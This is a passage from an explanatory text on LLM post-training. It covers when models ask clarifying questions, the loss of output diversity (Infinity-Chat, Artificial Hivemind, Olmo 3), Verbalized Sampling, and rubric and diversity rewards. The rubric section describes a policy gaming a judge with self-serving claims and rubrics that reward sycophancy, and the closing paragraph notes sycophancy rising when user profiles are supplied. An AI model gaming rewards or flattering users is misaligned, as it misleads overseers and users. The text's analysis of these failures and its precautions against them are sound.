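A good outcome after several exchanges does not show which reply produced it. Li and colleagues' abstention rewards give a single reward at the end of the whole conversation, so the model can be rewarded for a bad early guess if it later recovers. CollabLLM avoids this by simulating what follows each reply, but this takes a lot of computation. Scoring one reply with three continuations of two exchanges each takes up to six user messages and six further replies, plus the judge's work, while a standard reward model needs only one pass over the reply. Simulating only two exchanges saves computation but misses any effect that appears later.

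*Found in Conversation* avoids the problem of credit because its second stage trains the model only on its final answer. The teacher in that stage needs a complete version of the request, which is available for a math problem but not when a person is still working out what kind of story they want.

### Asking too much or too little

Training a model to ask more questions can also make it ask when it shouldn't. Wu and colleagues took a CollabLLM model trained on programming and tested it on clear and ambiguous questions about short passages. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% for the original model. But it also asked for needless clarification more often, and the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90.4% to 72.3%.

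Zhang and colleagues also trained models to choose between asking and answering. The Llama 2 version's choices matched human labels of ambiguous queries only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices with the same number of questions. Its choices better matched whether its direct answer would be correct, with 61.9% accuracy compared with 55.4% for random choices. Whether it asked a question therefore depended more on whether it could answer correctly than on whether the query was ambiguous.

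Newer models still tend to ask too little. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on problems with a known number of missing facts. On logic problems that lacked two facts, the models underestimated how much was missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. They often stopped asking before they had enough information to determine the answer. They could solve the same logic problems when given the missing facts, so the difficulty was finding out what they needed. Telling them how many facts were missing helped them only slightly to choose which ones to ask for.

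## What Infinity-Chat shows about requests with many good answers

Filling in the missing facts settles a math problem, but it doesn't settle a creative request. A parent who has explained everything about the child and the plot still leaves room for thousands of good bear stories, and people will disagree about which is best. Training that gives each reply a single score handles such requests badly. Suppose raters score three poems about the sea from 1 to 10 (the numbers are invented):

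| Poem | Half of the raters | The other half | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strange | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Comic | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Bland | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

The bland poem has the highest average, so training on average scores teaches a model to write it, although every rater likes one of the other two much more. Pairwise comparisons don't solve the problem, because raters split evenly on all three pairs. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives the poems equal scores, just as it would if nobody could tell them apart. Choosing a poem at random for each user would give an average rating of only 5.7. Offering the strange and comic poems together would let every user choose one they rate 9.

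### Twenty-five opinions on each reply

Most preference datasets have too few ratings per reply to reveal such splits. InstructGPT's usually had one. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called Infinity-Chat to study these splits. They had GPT-4o sort 37,426 short English requests that people had sent to GPT-4, and it labeled 26,070 as open-ended, meaning they have many acceptable answers. About 58% of these asked for creative writing and 15% for ideas, though a request could belong to several categories.

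For 50 of the requests, 25 people rated each of 15 replies from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of replies, for a total of 31,250 judgments. Raters often disagreed, and on some pairs their choices were spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other.

The researchers then compared automatic scores with average human ratings. The scores came from six leading reward models, four judge models, and the probabilities that 56 language models gave to the replies. All three kinds of score matched the human ratings less well when replies were similar in quality and when raters disagreed about them.

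Part of this drop is expected, because correlation falls when replies have similar average ratings, even if the reward model's errors stay the same size. For example, suppose a reward model's score equals the average human rating plus a random error of about 1 point. The correlation between the two is 0.71 among replies whose average ratings also vary by about 1 point, but 0.29 among replies whose averages vary by only 0.3 points. Averages are also less certain when raters disagree. The result therefore doesn't prove that reward models are especially bad at judging contested replies. It still matters for training, because a reward model gives different scores to replies that people like equally, and reinforcement learning acts on those differences.

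### How alike are the replies?

Jiang and colleagues also had 25 models write 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended requests. They compared the replies using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two embeddings have a similarity of 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 replies to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared several phrases in their descriptions of an iPhone case.

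Whether 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* compares it with pairs of replies to different requests, which have almost nothing in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) proposed a harder test. It used replies shared by the original researchers and looked at pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief.

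| Pairs of replies | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
| --- | --- |
| Different requests | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas | 20% to 32% |
| Same request, all pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* | 61% |

Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request in the same kind of prose. But the models' replies exceed 0.8 similarity two to three times as often as replies with different ideas do, so some of the similarity is real repetition.

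The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, where the replies seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each reply compared time to. In 2,150 of the original replies, 90% used a river and 3% used weaving. In 750 new replies from 15 models, the figures were 81% and 14%, and some replies offered several metaphors. So one idea dominated, and the many others were rare. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

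Neither study can establish whether models' answers are less varied than people's. Human writers might also often compare time to a river, a comparison that goes back to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of human answers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the conclusion by Jiang and colleagues that the solution had to come from training. Jiang's team had tried a sampling method meant to increase variety and found that most of the repetition remained. Schaeffer's team pointed out that one sampling method's failure is little evidence about other remedies, and that this method had never been shown to increase variety. They tested five rewordings of the request, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five spread the embeddings out more.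 Under the strongest ones, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies that the labeling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and nobody checked whether the new metaphors were any good. Another version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious and treats both training and sampling as parts of the solution.

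The basic measurement of repetition has held up. Across the 15 newer models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, replies from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805. The reanalysis did not cover the results on reward models.

### Where the variety is lost

Preference training could plausibly reduce variety, since it raises the probability of replies that score well and lowers that of the rest. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to summarize Reddit posts. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, before and after reinforcement learning. Afterward, the summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning, though they contradicted one another about as often as before. Strengthening the KL penalty, which should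 keep the model closer to its more varied starting point, reduced variety further.

In the same study, the model trained with reinforcement learning also did better than the supervised one, including on news articles, which it had not trained on. Early tests on general instructions showed no meaningful difference in variety, perhaps because the measures work poorly on long replies.

Later work finds that much of the loss happens before preference training begins. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 through every stage. They measured how much 16 replies to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The changes are percentages of the base model's diversity:

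| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety while imitating replies written by just two models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some variety when it trained on replies from more sources, so DPO had more to remove. Models supplied or judged the preference pairs for both versions, so these figures don't measure the effect of human preferences.

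Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct replies, about 83% of the drop in variety remained on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems. They also cite *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), which found that preference-tuned models can be *more* varied when only high-quality replies count.

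Creative writing shows the trade-off most clearly. The base model's 16 attempts at a story prompt amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories, while those of the finished Think and Instruct models amounted to about 2.6. Yet a judge model picked the finished models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety but won only about half its comparisons. Someone who wants one story is better off with a finished model, but people who ask for several get less variety, and so do readers if thousands of people ask for one each.

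### A taste for familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters themselves push models toward similar replies. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters favor familiar text, the preference data will be biased toward it even when an unusual reply is just as good.

To test this, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer that raters had judged equally correct and measured how predictable each reply was to a base model. Raters tended to score the more predictable reply higher for helpfulness, and the result was similar with two base models. However, a more predictable reply may also be clearer or better organized than an equally correct one, and raters could be rewarding that.

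The researchers describe the bias as an addition to the reward:

r(x, y) = true quality + α log π_ref(y | x)

Here α is the strength of the taste for familiar text. Putting this reward into the solution behind DPO shows what it does to replies of equal quality. Training raises each one's original probability to the power

γ = 1 + α / β

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose three equally good bear stories have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and α equals β, so that γ is 2. After training, the probabilities are 78%, 20% and 2%. Raters need only a slight preference for the familiar story, because when quality is tied, that preference decides everything. A weaker KL penalty (a smaller β) makes the effect stronger.

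This is probably only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues measured variety in poems at each training stage of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. It fell from 45% in the base model to 21% after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, and then to 11% after DPO.

Their remedy needs no training. The prompt asks for five stories with a probability for each, instead of one story. When the researchers used an ordinary prompt to have a model continue the words "Without a goodbye," it wrote three stories in which a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. The new prompt produced a friend's farewell email, the death of the last star, and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song.

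People rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, most of the gain from Verbalized Sampling comes from asking for a list, and asking for probabilities adds little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method had no advantage over simply asking for every answer. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 92.8% of the valid answers with the plain request and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

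A finished model can still write the rarer stories when given the right prompt, so post-training must keep some of the variety but make it less likely to appear.

### Scoring a reply against written criteria

Rubric rewards are the main alternative to a single preference score for requests that a program can't check. A judge model scores each reply against a list of criteria written for that prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, based on a reference answer. Each criterion had to make sense on its own and carried one of four labels with a fixed weight. The reward is

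r(x, y) = total weight of the criteria that the reply meets / total weight of all criteria

For the bear story, a short rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Label | Weight | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The bear befriends a seal and goes home | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| A four-year-old could follow the story | Important | 0.7 | No |
| The characters speak | Optional | 0.3 | Yes |
| The story avoids frightening scenes | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes |

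The reply earns 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. If the rubric has only one criterion and a program judges it, this is the checkable reward used for Tülu 3. In a second version, which worked better overall, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the reply one score from 1 to 10.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one experiment they trained on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested on 1,000 others:

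| Training | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a good answer accounts for nearly eight points of the gain, and turning that answer into a rubric adds about four more. HealthBench also grades replies with rubrics, which favors models trained that way. On a multiple-choice science test, which isn't graded with rubrics, the relative gain over a judge's plain score was at most 7%. Using the same list of criteria for every prompt did worse than writing a rubric for each one.

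Rubrics have since spread to larger models such as MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment in which using program checks for some problems and rubrics for others worked better than using either alone.

Doctors agree on much of what a good answer to an open-ended medical question contains, but people don't agree in the same way about poems. If a rubric for the three sea poems rewards a surprising image, it builds in the taste of the raters who liked the strange one. If it lists only what everyone wants, such as a poem about the sea in fewer than 20 lines, all three poems get full marks. This can be useful because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of replies with equal rewards, so the rubric would at least not train the model to prefer the bland poem, though it also couldn't train the model to write a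 better one.

StepFun, a Chinese company, uses both kinds of reward for spoken conversation. According to *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026), long training on checkable answers alone made an audio model accurate but terse and emotionally flat. For its successor, a reward model uses a rubric to score requirements the developers can write down, such as a format or a persona. For qualities like tone and naturalness, it compares the reply with a reference reply. The score on a test of multi-turn spoken dialogue rose from 24.6 to 41.2, although other parts of the training had also changed.

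### How a policy can exploit a rubric

A rubric reward is still a score, so a policy can learn to raise it without improving the reply. A story could open with "Here is a gentle tale, perfect for a four-year-old", and a careless judge might accept that claim as meeting the criterion. The criteria can also be wrong. Even a judge that perfectly applied the supportiveness criteria, which penalized replies for challenging the user, would reward sycophancy.

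Developers of software agents have devised several precautions that might also work for writing. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), the judge considers one criterion at a time and must quote the passage that shows any violation it finds. It may also answer that a criterion doesn't apply. The instructions in *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) forbid two criteria that measure the same thing, which would count it twice. They also reserve negative criteria for visible faults, so that a reply doesn't lose points merely for being less than excellent. *Reward Engine* (2026) tests a reward on counterexamples before using it. After each repair, it reruns the earlier cases to check that the repair hasn't broken anything. The reward then doesn't change while it is in use.

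None of this helps when a reply honestly meets every criterion but is still dull, because a rubric can only reward qualities that someone thought to write down.

### Training for variety and for individual taste

Another approach rewards variety directly. Suppose a policy writes four bear stories that score 8, 8, 8 and 7 for quality. In the first three the bear learns to share, and in the fourth the seal turns out to be a smuggler. The average is 7.75, so GRPO makes the smuggler story less likely. If a story gets 2 extra points for a plot that no other story in the group uses, the fourth one scores 9 and the average becomes 8.25, so training makes the smuggler story more likely and the other three less likely. The bonus has to stay small enough that the policy can't raise its reward just by being odd.

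*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) both use reinforcement learning to pursue quality and diversity together. Karouzos and colleagues list other proposals, including versions of preference training that account for diversity. They argue that changing how a model is run after training can't fully replace such methods. For example, turning off Olmo 3 Think's written reasoning made its answers less accurate but hardly more varied.

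Variety helps only if each person ends up with a reply they like. A model can offer several replies and let the user choose, as with the strange and comic poems, or it can learn what that user prefers. Learning preferences requires evidence about individuals, which is lost when ratings are averaged. It also risks sycophancy, which increased when models received a profile of the user. A model would have to adapt to someone's taste in poems without also adapting its factual answers to that person's beliefs.
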